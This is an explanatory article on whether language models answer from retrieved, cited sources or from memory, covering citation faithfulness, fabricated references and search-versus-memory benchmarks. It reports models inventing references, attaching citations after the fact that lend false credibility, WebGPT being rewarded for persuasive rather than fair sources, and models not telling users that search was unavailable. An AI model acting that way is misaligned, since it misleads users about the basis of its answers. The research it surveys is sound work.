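# Answering from retrieved, cited sources or from a language model's memory

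## Two ways for a language model to answer a question

A language model is a program that continues text. It answers a question by producing one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The facts in its answer can come from the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, or from documents that a search system finds and places in the model's input. What a model can state from its weights alone is its parametric memory. Engineers call the step of finding and adding documents retrieval. Current chatbots can usually use either source, and a user cannot always tell which one an answer came from.

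The choice affects how recent an answer can be, what it costs to produce, and whether a reader has anything to check it against.

### Answering from memory

During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in existing text. This works as severe compression. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) cites a model with 8 billion parameters (individual weights) that takes up about 32 gigabytes. Its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes by the paper's estimate.

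Most of those 32 gigabytes do not hold retrievable facts either. To measure capacity, Morris and colleagues trained small models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, so any successful prediction had to come from storage. Capacity levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The largest model they trained had 1.5 billion parameters. If that rate also holds at 8 billion, a model of that size can store a little under 4 gigabytes, roughly one two-thousandth of the size of its training text.

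This compression preserves common facts better than rare ones. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 201 models on about 1,300 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Among models with published weights, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the parameter count, and newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. Li explains that developers can fit reasoning skill into fewer parameters, but a fact like the founding year of a minor journal can't be derived from anything else, so the model has to use bits to store it. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name the field and one real work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations.

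Memory can also hold the outline of a fact without its details. For years Li has asked new models about a hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave made-up names for the contest's challenges, though it was right that the contest existed. In February 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real challenges.

In a closed-book test, a language model answers without search or documents. Asked "Who is the President of Peru?", it computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. If the training text tied the office to one name far more often than to any other, the model will probably give that name. In March 2018, Martín Vizcarra replaced Pedro Pablo Kuczynski as president. A model whose training text ended in 2017 would still answer "Kuczynski", just as fluently as before. This is called a stale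 answer, meaning one that was once true but no longer is.

Developers usually publish a knowledge cutoff, the date after which the training data contains nothing, but it is a rough guide at best. *LLMLagBench* (2025) examined GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with a declared cutoff of July 2024, and found that its reliable knowledge ended around September 2023. When asked for its cutoff, the model gave September 2021. It declined to answer 5.9% of questions about events before the measured cutoff and 32.2% of questions about later events, so it still attempted about two thirds of the later ones.

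The boundary also varies by subject. *Dated Data* (2024) gives the example of someone who takes tax advice from a model with an advertised cutoff of 2023, unaware that its knowledge of the tax code stops in 2022. The paper traces such gaps to imperfect removal of duplicate documents and to web snapshots whose contents do not match their dates. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge can also extend a few months past its stated cutoff.

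### Answering from retrieved documents

The other route puts a library between the question and the answer. Researchers call it retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, after Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Systems differ a good deal in the details, but the Peru question would typically pass through these steps:

1. The system forms a query. It may forward the question unchanged, or the model may write its own search terms, such as "Peru president sworn in".
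2. A search engine or a private index fetches candidate documents and ranks them. Some ranking methods count shared words. Others turn the question and each passage into lists of numbers, called vectors, and compare those, which can match a passage that uses different words. Many systems rank twice, with a quick method over everything and a slower one over the best few dozen.
3. The model reads what survives the ranking. This may be a whole page, a passage of a hundred words, or only the snippet that the search engine shows for the page.
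4. The model writes its answer, token by token as before. Now, though, its input contains a report that Vizcarra has taken office, which makes "Vizcarra" a far more probable continuation.
5. The model, or a separate program that runs after it, attaches a marker that points from the statement to a document.

A search-augmented model may go round the first three steps several times before it writes anything.

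Lewis and colleagues, most of them at Facebook AI Research, built a compact version of this in 2020. They cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and turned each into a vector. For every question the system fetched a handful of passages with the best-matching vectors (five or ten during training, a number tuned separately for the tests), and a small text generator read the question together with each of them. In the simpler of their two designs, the probability of an answer *y* to a question *x* is a weighted sum over the retrieved passages *z*:

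p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

The first factor is the retriever's estimate of how relevant a passage is. The second is the probability the generator assigns to the answer given that passage. An answer scores well if relevant passages make it likely.

On Natural Questions, a standard set of real users' questions, the RAG system matched the reference answer 44.5% of the time. Two closed-book versions of a model with 11 billion parameters scored 34.5% and 36.6%, though the RAG system's generator had only 400 million parameters. All of these models are long obsolete, but the comparison still shows that a smaller model that looks facts up can outperform a much larger one that relies on memory.

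The Peru question comes from the same paper. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the system about each using a copy of Wikipedia from each date. It named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 copy, and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 copy. When the copy and the leaders came from different years, accuracy fell to 12% in one pairing and 4% in the other. Replacing the copy of Wikipedia was enough to make the answers current or outdated, without retraining the system.

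A language model still uses its memory when it is given documents, so an answer that comes with sources usually combines the two. On Natural Questions, the system answered 11.8% of questions correctly even when no retrieved passage contained the answer. In another test, it wrote quiz clues about Ernest Hemingway. A retrieved passage helped it begin the title "The Sun Also Rises", and the generator could then finish the title from its own weights.

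### What each route offers

Answering from memory is faster and takes less computation than retrieval, because the model doesn't have to search, wait for a server or read extra text. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) tries to reduce the storage and computation that retrieval adds by training a separate memory module on evidence the system has already retrieved. Answering from memory also works without a connection. Because it doesn't depend on what is on the web when the question is asked, a misleading page published that morning can't change the answer. The model may still repeat older errors, since much of its training text came from the web.

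Retrieval can be as current as its index, and it can find the rare facts that Li's tests show are poorly retained in a model's weights. It also gives the reader sources to inspect. A model can write references from memory too, but some of them will be fabricated, citing works that do not exist. Retrieved sources can still be wrong, and Lewis and colleagues conceded that Wikipedia, or any other outside source, will probably never be entirely factual.

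### Correct, supported and faithful

Readers can judge a cited answer by its correctness, support and faithfulness. An answer is correct if it is true, whatever its citations show. A claim is supported if it follows from the text of the source cited for it. A citation is faithful if the source influenced the answer.

Many papers write "faithful" where they mean "supported". *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes support from influence, though its formal definition of a faithful citation requires both. Treating influence as a separate property allows for a case the paper illustrates, in which the model used a document that does not contain the statement.

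The invented answers below all respond to the Peru question in December 2018, when Vizcarra held the office.

| Answer | What happened | Correct | Supported | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vizcarra | The model took the name from a report of his swearing-in and cited that report | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vizcarra | The model answered from memory and cited a travel guide to Lima | Yes | No | No |
| Kuczynski | The model gave a stale answer from memory, then cited a 2017 article that calls him president | No | Yes | No |
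| Keiko Fujimori | The model misread an article about her defeat in the 2016 election and cited it | No | No | Yes |

Readers can find out whether a source supports a claim by opening it. Evaluators who do this at scale report citation recall, the share of statements that their sources fully support, and citation precision, the share of citations that contribute support. Checking whether the claim is correct may require reading other sources. Faithfulness, meaning whether the model actually relied on the source it cites, is harder to check because the text can look identical either way. Wallat and colleagues imagine a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany and cites a document that says so. The model may have relied on the document, or it may have already had the answer in its weights and then searched for a source that matched. They call the second case post-rationalisation,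 and *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes the result as a "misleading facade of credibility".

A model that attaches citations by matching words will sooner or later cite a source that does not support its answer. In the Berlin example, that source is a document that praises the city's night-life and never mentions that it is the capital. How the model chose a citation hardly matters to a reader who opens the source and finds that it supports a true answer, but most readers will not open every source.

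Wallat and colleagues looked for this habit in Command R+, a model that Cohere had trained to cite retrieved documents. They had it answer questions from five Wikipedia passages, copied a short phrase from each answer into a different document, and ran the question again. Among the reruns that repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time when it was a random one, and 57% of the time when it was a relevant passage that the model had previously left uncited. Because the 57% comes from one model in a test designed to provoke the habit, it does not measure how often citations are unfaithful in ordinary use.

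Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, later ran a similar test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model, counted every rerun, and found lower rates. When they planted four words of the model's answer in another passage, between 9% and 15% of citations moved to that passage on three sets of questions about Wikipedia passages, and about 3% did so on a set drawn from the web. In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. After the researchers added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon. Three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model, with rewards for correct answers, showed no improvement.

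The two studies used different models and scoring methods, so the gap between 57% and 15% can't be attributed to a single cause. A citation that moves doesn't prove that the answer came from memory, because the model may have read the right passage and then attached the wrong citation. The experiments do show that a few matching words can be enough to make a model cite the wrong source, even when the right one is still available.

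### Two systems built to be checked

Developers began having models cite their sources in good part because the people grading answers for accuracy during training could not research every claim from scratch. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) had a model collect the evidence for the graders. They gave GPT-3 a text-only browser with commands to search Bing, follow links, scroll, find words on a page and quote an extract. When it finished browsing, the model wrote its answer from the extracts it had saved.

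WebGPT learned the commands from about 6,000 examples of people using the same browser. Graders then compared pairs of answers, and the team trained a reward model to predict the graders' preferences. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one that the reward model scored highest. On questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, graders preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the forum's top-voted answers 69% of the time.

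Nakano and colleagues acknowledged several weaknesses in WebGPT. It sometimes quoted highly unreliable pages, and it answered one question by saying that the power of thought can make a wish come true. It also tended to accept a question's assumptions. Because graders saw only the references the model picked, training rewarded it for picking persuasive ones, even if they didn't reflect the evidence fairly. Citations also made its answers look more authoritative, which could lead people to rely on them too much.

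The following year, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) presented GopherCite, a DeepMind system with 280 billion parameters. It sent the question to Google and backed each answer with a quotation. Software restricted the model's output while it quoted, so that every quotation matched its source word for word. Human raters judged whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to support it. GopherCite passed both tests on 80% of a filtered set of Natural Questions, close to the 83.5% for reference answers with human-selected evidence, and on 67% of the Reddit questions. When it abstained on the roughly 30% of questions where its reward model gave the lowest scores, the figures rose to about 90% and 80%. The test sets were small, with 115 and 121 questions.

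An exact quotation guarantees less than it seems to. GopherCite had search results in its input throughout, but it wrote its answer before the quotation, and Menick and colleagues did not claim that the quotation was the reason for the answer. A single quotation can also be cherry-picked. Some true statements cannot be supported by any short quotation. For example, supporting "No US President was ever an AI researcher" would require checking every president's occupations.

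GopherCite failed most clearly on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it replied "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it replied that they burn them and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. WebGPT did much better, with 75% of its answers true and 54% both true and informative. The two teams used different graders and procedures, so the scores are not directly comparable, but Nakano and colleagues had told their graders to look for trustworthy references, while GopherCite used whatever Google returned.

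Menick and colleagues thought the task was part of the problem, because people rarely publish denials of things that nobody believes. If nobody has written that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, a system that must quote a source cannot find a quote to support the true answer.

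## Why references recalled from memory are often invented

WebGPT and GopherCite could cite only pages they had retrieved, but a model that answers from memory can write a complete reference whether or not the work exists.

### How a model writes a reference

Ordinary training does not link a fact to the document it came from. Few pages repeat their author, title and journal beside each claim, so a claim and its source rarely appear side by side in the training text. In *Rethinking Search*, Metzler, Tay and colleagues (2021) called the language models of the time "dilettantes", partly because they could not point to supporting documents in their training text. These models had learned how words follow one another, but not which documents and authors the words came from.

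References are easy to imitate because they nearly all have the same form. Suppose a user asks for a paper on fatigue in welded steel connections. The model writes a surname that is common in that literature, a plausible year, a title made of words engineers often use together, and a journal that publishes such work. It produces each piece as a likely continuation of the ones before it and never looks anything up. As with other facts, the reference is more likely to be right for a famous paper than for an obscure one.

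The errors fit this account. In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023), 98% of the journal articles that ChatGPT invented carried the name of a real journal. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, found that models often give a real paper's first author correctly and then make up the coauthors. A likely reason is that articles shorten citations in the text to the first author and "et al.", so the first author's name appears far more often than the coauthors' names. Frequency seems to matter for whole names too. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated that real researchers named in invented references have 68.8% more publications than those named in comparable real references.

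Training a model on more scientific papers doesn't solve the problem by itself. Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, compared models trained further on scientific publications with the general models they were built from. They asked each model for a paragraph on a scientific concept, then for references, which they looked up in Crossref, a registry of publications. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of references that exist with whether the model supplied enough references. The scientific model scored lower than the general one in every pair. For example, the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 2 scored 0.30, and its scientific version scored 0.18.

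### From ChatGPT in 2023 to ten models in 2026

In April 2023 Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 84 short literature reviews on subjects such as Stonehenge and Brexit. They searched for all 636 cited works by hand and called an article fabricated only after browsing the journal issue it was supposed to be in. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were to works that do not exist. Among the references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's contained a substantive error, most often a wrong year, volume or page number.

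In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) ran a much larger test on ten small and mid-range models. The prompts covered 101 topics in structural engineering, climate and environmental science, biomedicine, and AI. Each prompt asked for at least eight papers and told the model to cite only those it was confident existed. One version asked for recent advances and the other for the most influential papers, and Naser ran each prompt three times. Including replies to some further prompts described below, the models produced 69,557 citations.

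Naser looked for each citation in Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, three large catalogues of scholarly work, and scored the match out of 100. Shared title words counted for up to 60 points, the authors for up to 20 and the year for up to 20. Citations that scored at least 80 counted as real, and Naser classed the rest as hallucinated.

These weights make title errors count more than author errors. A reference with the right authors and year scores about 74 and fails if it drops a six-word subtitle from a fourteen-word title, but one with the right title and year scores 80 and passes even if its authors are entirely wrong.

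| Model | Citations | No match at 80 points | No match at 65 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 3,293 | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8,471 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8,105 | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7,824 | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6,802 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 7,976 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7,745 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
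| Llama 4 Scout | 8,952 | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

The published range of 11.4% to 56.8% uses the stricter cut-off. Lowering it to 65 points reduces the share of unmatched citations across all ten models from 41.7% to 17.4%. A spot check supports the lower figure, because a model with web access looked up 75 citations that had scored between 65 and 79 and found that 71 were real. More than half of the citations that Naser calls hallucinated are therefore probably garbled references to real papers. Newer models aren't always safer, since Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than its predecessor at both cut-offs.

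The rates by type of request don't fit these totals. Naser reports that 74.1% of citations failed when the prompt asked for recent work and 55.0% when it asked for influential work, but the overall rate is 41.7%, which is lower than any average of those two rates could be. A higher rate for recent work makes sense, since fewer training pages mention a recent paper and some recent papers appeared after the training data ends. Every model did worse on recent work, by 12 to 24 percentage points.

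The appendix suggests an explanation. The 69,557 citations come from all 15,150 replies, including those to a set of prompts in which models chose five papers from a list they were given. Nearly all of those choices should match a database. If this explanation is right, the rates in the table understate how often the same models fail when they work from memory, while the strict cut-off overstates how many of the failures are inventions. The published totals don't allow a reader to correct for both errors.

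Naser also found no citations in 3,030 replies to prompts that explicitly told the models not to cite papers. Naser concludes from this that models fabricate references only because users ask for them. But the result shows that the models followed an instruction, not what they would do if the prompt didn't mention references.

Agreement between models is a more useful signal that a title is real. Of the titles that only one model named, 16.5% matched a catalogue entry, compared with 87.4% of those named by two models and 95.6% of those named by three or more. Repeating a prompt three times with a single model also helped. Of the titles that appeared in only one run, 28.6% matched, compared with 88.9% of those that appeared in at least two. An invented title tends to change from run to run because the training text contains no fixed string for the model to reproduce. The supplied lists may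 have inflated these gains, though, because models that choose from the same list will often pick the same real papers. Filtering by agreement would also discard real but obscure works that only one model recalled.

The unmatched share also differed by subject, at 26.6% in AI and 50.1% in structural engineering, where much of the literature requires a subscription. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on three psychiatric conditions. According to Naser's summary, the model fabricated 6% of references on major depression and 28% to 29% on less familiar disorders.

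### Tests of stronger models

Naser left out the largest models, but Topaz and colleagues included several. In April and July 2026 they tested 26 models, without web search, on 69 biomedical passages, each missing one reference. The models had to supply the full reference with an identifier. Fifty of the passages had been published with a fabricated reference, so there may be no real paper that fits some of them.

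Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, with 10.2% of its replies giving a title that appeared in none of four indexes. The rate was low partly because the model declined 52.1% of the requests. When it answered, it fabricated a title 21.3% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined and fabricated titles in 13.0% of its replies. At the high end, the very small Ministral 3B fabricated titles in 98.4%. Across the five models released in 2026, the rate was 35.3%.

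Many references to real papers still had errors. GPT-5.5 named a real paper with a working identifier in 75.8% of replies, but got the authors, journal and year all correct in only 48.1%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 76.6% and 19.9%. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the stricter measure, at 54.6%. One model gave the exact title of a study of fat tissue and heart disease with the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics.

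GPT-5.5 did better when it could choose which papers to name. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) gave it the titles and abstracts of 1,000 papers and asked for 20 relevant references for each. They ran the test at low and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much computation the model uses before answering. Matching software verified 78.3% of the references at low effort and 84.8% at high effort. It found no acceptable match for 12.4% at low effort and 6.8% at high effort, and classed the rest as possible matches. Some of the unmatched works may exist but be missing from the databases searched.

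The summaries of GPT-5.5's reasoning included language about checking and uncertainty more often at high effort. But within each effort level, replies whose summaries had more of this language did not contain more verified references. A model's remark that it has checked a reference is therefore weak evidence that the reference is real.

Models would invent fewer references if they declined to answer more often, but only Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined a substantial share of Topaz and colleagues' requests. Mobini and colleagues cite an argument by Kalai and colleagues that common training and evaluation methods encourage models to guess when unsure. The studies by Topaz and colleagues and by Mobini and colleagues do not cover any model released after May 2026.

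### Training a model to cite from memory

Some researchers have tried to teach models which document each fact comes from. Metzler and colleagues at Google proposed, but did not build, a single model to replace the search index. It would learn the contents of a whole collection of documents, answer questions about them, and cite the relevant ones in support.

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tried the idea on a small scale in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*. They trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on 100,000 short documents about fictitious people. Each document had an identifier built from the surnames in it, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". They then taught the model to give an answer followed by an identifier, using questions about half of the documents, and tested it on the other half.

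The identifier's position made a large difference. Placing it once, at the beginning or end of a document, worked poorly. Khalifa and colleagues suspect that the model linked it to the whole document rather than to the separate facts in it. With the identifier after every sentence, the model's first choice was the right document for 47.3% of the questions it had answered correctly. Repeating the identifier required about 80% more training text and made the model worse at predicting ordinary prose. The method also required training on several copies of each document, each with the sentences in a different order.

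Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, moved on to Wikipedia, scientific papers, ordinary web pages and newly written fictional documents. They used titles as identifiers and a model with 7 billion parameters. When they only added the title to the end of each passage, citation precision was 2.4% on questions about scientific papers. They then generated extra training exercises. Some gave the model a title and asked about the document's contents, and others gave it facts from several documents and required it to cite their titles. Precision rose to 32.6% on the scientific questions and reached between 24.4% and 30.9% on the other three sets.

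Software restricted the citations to titles in the collection, so the model could not invent a source. It could still choose the wrong one, and roughly seven in ten citations failed the test. GPT-4.1 gave much better answers to the scientific questions but scored zero for citation precision. That comparison is a little unfair, since GPT-4.1 was not trained on these titles and its output was unrestricted. Huang and colleagues generally got their best results by combining memory with retrieved documents. Citations from memory helped most when the search results were poor.

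### Matching an answer to the training text

Another option is to leave the model unchanged and search its training data after it answers. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute has full access to the training text, which for the largest of these models is about 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents.

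OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of an answer that also appear word for word in the training data. A sorted index makes this fast, just as alphabetical order makes it faster to find a word in a dictionary. The system keeps the longest and most unusual stretches, roughly one for every 20 tokens of the answer, fetches up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by how well their words match the question and answer. The search takes about 4.5 seconds on average.

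If OLMo writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, a reader can open training documents that contain the same words, often with a link to the original web page. This can help with fact-checking. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the answer or as citations for it.

A matching phrase may occur in thousands of documents, and the system shows only ten of them, chosen at random. The model may also have learned the fact from a page that worded it differently, which an exact search will miss. And it can produce a matching string without having copied it. In one example, OLMo solves a competition problem by calculating that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten, and the system finds the same calculation in the training data, but any model that could do the arithmetic might write that line.

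Even a copied passage can be hard to trace after small changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupted the match and left short fragments that many files share, so for longer snippets the true source no longer ranked first. Some methods estimate how much a training document influenced an answer, but Liu and colleagues consider them too computationally intensive for trillions of tokens.

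### Invented references in papers and court filings

Fabricated references are appearing in a growing number of scientific papers. Topaz and colleagues audited about 2.5 million biomedical papers for *The Lancet* and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, according to a summary in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026). In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Some of these references may have come from deliberate manipulation or from paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent papers.

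Zhao and colleagues counted references with untraceable titles in three preprint archives and PubMed Central, a library of journal articles. They then subtracted the rate from before ChatGPT, when untraceable titles came from formatting errors and gaps in the databases. The excess was about 147,000 references for 2025, assuming that the trend up to August continued for the rest of the year. When biology preprints containing invented references later appeared in PubMed Central, 85.3% of those references were still in the published version.

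For PubMed Central alone, Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 invented references in August 2025, twice as many as the *Lancet* audit found in more than three years. The *Lancet* team examined only references with a DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) or a PubMed number, and counted one as fabricated only if the identifier led to a different work and the title could not be found anywhere, so their count is a minimum. Zhao and colleagues include references without identifiers, but they assume the ordinary error rate has stayed the same since 2022.

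Lawyers have had similar problems. Zhao and colleagues cite an April 2026 *New York Times* report in which a top law firm blamed AI hallucinations for errors in a court filing.

### Checking that a reference exists

People check less than they say they do. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a survey in which 87% of researchers said they always verify references from AI, while 42% copied reference entries without checking them. The same paper found invented references even from models with web search, so the following steps are useful for those too:

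1. Open the DOI or PubMed number and compare the title there with the title in the reference. A working link may lead to an unrelated paper.
2. If the identifier is missing or wrong, search for the exact title in Crossref, OpenAlex or Semantic Scholar. An entry in Google Scholar isn't enough, because Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries there for works that exist only in other papers' reference lists.
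3. Compare every author, the year and the journal. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, includes a reference with a real title and the correct conference but the wrong authors, all of them prominent in the field.
4. If nothing turns up, look through the contents of the journal issue, or search a library catalogue if the work is a book. Databases have gaps, so a failed search doesn't prove that the work is fabricated.
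5. Copy the full reference from the publisher or database and discard the model's version.

Asking the chatbot whether its reference is real is an unreliable check. Walters and Wilder noted that ChatGPT often answered such questions incorrectly in 2023. Automatic checkers are better suited to a first pass. Badalova and Mayr tried five of them on 104 references, 33 of which had problems. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. HalluCiteChecker flagged fewer sound references, 20, but missed 15 of the 33 with problems.

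A reference that passes these checks points to a real work, but the work may not contain the claim it is cited for. Zhao and colleagues consider this kind of error more common than invented titles, and harder to detect. The checks also can't show whether the work is reliable, or whether the model used it in writing the answer.

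## When searching beats memory, and when it does not

Search helps most when the model doesn't have the fact in memory. When it does, or when the question calls for reasoning, searching may add time and expense without improving the answer, and it can sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. This is often hard to see in published scores, because products with and without search usually differ in other ways too, such as model size or how much computation they are allowed to use.

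### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test runs one model on the same questions with search on and with search off, and keeps everything else the same. Some questions should concern events after the knowledge cutoff, since the model can't answer those from memory. Others should be about familiar facts, to measure the downsides of search when it isn't needed. The results should list correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately.

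Abstentions matter because leaving them out can reverse a ranking. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, gave five commercial models 200 multiple-choice questions about news published on 17 and 18 November 2025, which was after the models' training data ended, as far as the researchers knew. Each question had four answers and a fifth option, "Not enough information to answer". These are the scores without search:

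| Model | Correct, out of all questions | Correct, out of questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 39% | 69% |
| GPT-5 mini | 37% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32% | 77% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 24% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19% | 79% |

The second column ranks the models in the reverse order of the first. Claude 3.5 Haiku leads the second column because it answered only 47 questions, presumably the ones where it had the best clues. The denominator also changes how useful search appears. With search on, GPT-5 mini answered 82.5% of all the questions correctly, a gain of about 46 percentage points. Among only the questions it answered, search raised its score from 72% to 96%, a gain of 24 points.

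The same trade-off appears in newer models. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Claude Fable 5 came first on a test of factual recall by the firm Artificial Analysis but 15th on a companion measure of how often a model answers wrongly instead of admitting it doesn't know. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on closed-book questions and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. Counting only the correct answers would make that look like an improvement.

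AI laboratories seldom publish a model's error rates both with and without search, but OpenAI did so for GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* gives rates of 1.1%, 1.4% and 3.7% for gpt-5-thinking on three public tests of long factual answers. *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* gives 0.7%, 0.8% and 1.0% on the same tests. The largest drop, from 3.7% to 1.0%, is on FActScore, which asks for biographies. The charts give only error rates, so they don't show whether the model also said less when it could search.

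OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has no equivalent. Its section on hallucinations covers only conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error, and those are much harder than ordinary use. Another test gave the model a task that needed a search while the search tool was unavailable, and recorded how often its final message didn't mention that the tool was unavailable. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol left this out ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. A user who has switched search on may therefore still get an answer from memory without being told. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reported that two Stanford researchers complained that the card doesn't always explain properly how OpenAI ran its tests.

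### Which facts a model is likely to lack

In *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), Mallen, Asai and colleagues tested models on PopQA, a set of 14,267 questions they generated from a public database of facts. Retrieval helped most with rarely mentioned subjects, and they proposed that a model should retrieve only when it needs to. The models they tested are now obsolete, but the pattern agrees with Li's later results on obscure facts.

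How accurately a model answers from memory depends on a fact's subject as well as its rarity. Mosolova and Seddah (2026), in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, tested 30 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on quiz questions. The models did well on history, geography and mathematics, and much worse on celebrities, music, films and news. All 30 picked the right diameter for a golden sphere in the Indian town of Auroville, but only four correctly identified what is on the pin that Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*, gets from a merchant.

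People's scores on these quizzes fell gradually as the questions got harder, but a model that was weak on a topic did about equally badly on beginner and expert questions. So a question that looks easy to a person may still need a search.

Search can also make up for a small memory, as in Lewis and colleagues' test. In *Search From the Start*, Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026) trained small models on text with search queries and results inserted into it. On average over eight sets of questions, a 400-million-parameter model that could search outscored a 3-billion-parameter model that could not, despite being trained with about 6,700 times less computation. These are two different models, so this isn't the controlled comparison described above. The result shows that the small model could use search results, but the researchers triggered a search on every question, so they didn't test whether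 it could identify which questions required one.

### Searching to confirm a guess

Search agents are models that run many searches before they answer. Developers often test them on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions meant to require sustained browsing. A typical question asks for the name of a school and gives clues such as a three-day event in 2002 and a graduation ceremony in 2003. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) found that a large part of a high score can come from the model's memory rather than from searching.

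In the first experiment, the researchers took away the models' tools. MiniMax M2.5 still correctly answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 20.4%. On a Chinese counterpart of the test, Kimi K2.6 reached 62.0%. These figures are on the high side because the researchers counted a question as solved if any of four attempts was right, and they told the models to make their best guess. A person who asked each question once would get fewer correct answers.

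With tools, and by the same count, MiniMax gained 28.5 points and DeepSeek gained 49.4, bringing them to about 73% and 70%. These similar totals don't show how well each model searches, because MiniMax could already answer more than twice as many questions without tools.

In the second experiment, the researchers used a version of BrowseComp with a fixed library of documents. Annotators had marked the documents that support each answer. The researchers deleted those and left the irrelevant ones, including decoys that look relevant. The agents could still search, but could no longer find the answer.

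| Model | Closed-book | Search, with supporting documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

Every model did worse with this search, which returned useless results, than with no search. They could have scored about 26% by ignoring the results and giving their own guesses, but they dropped correct answers.

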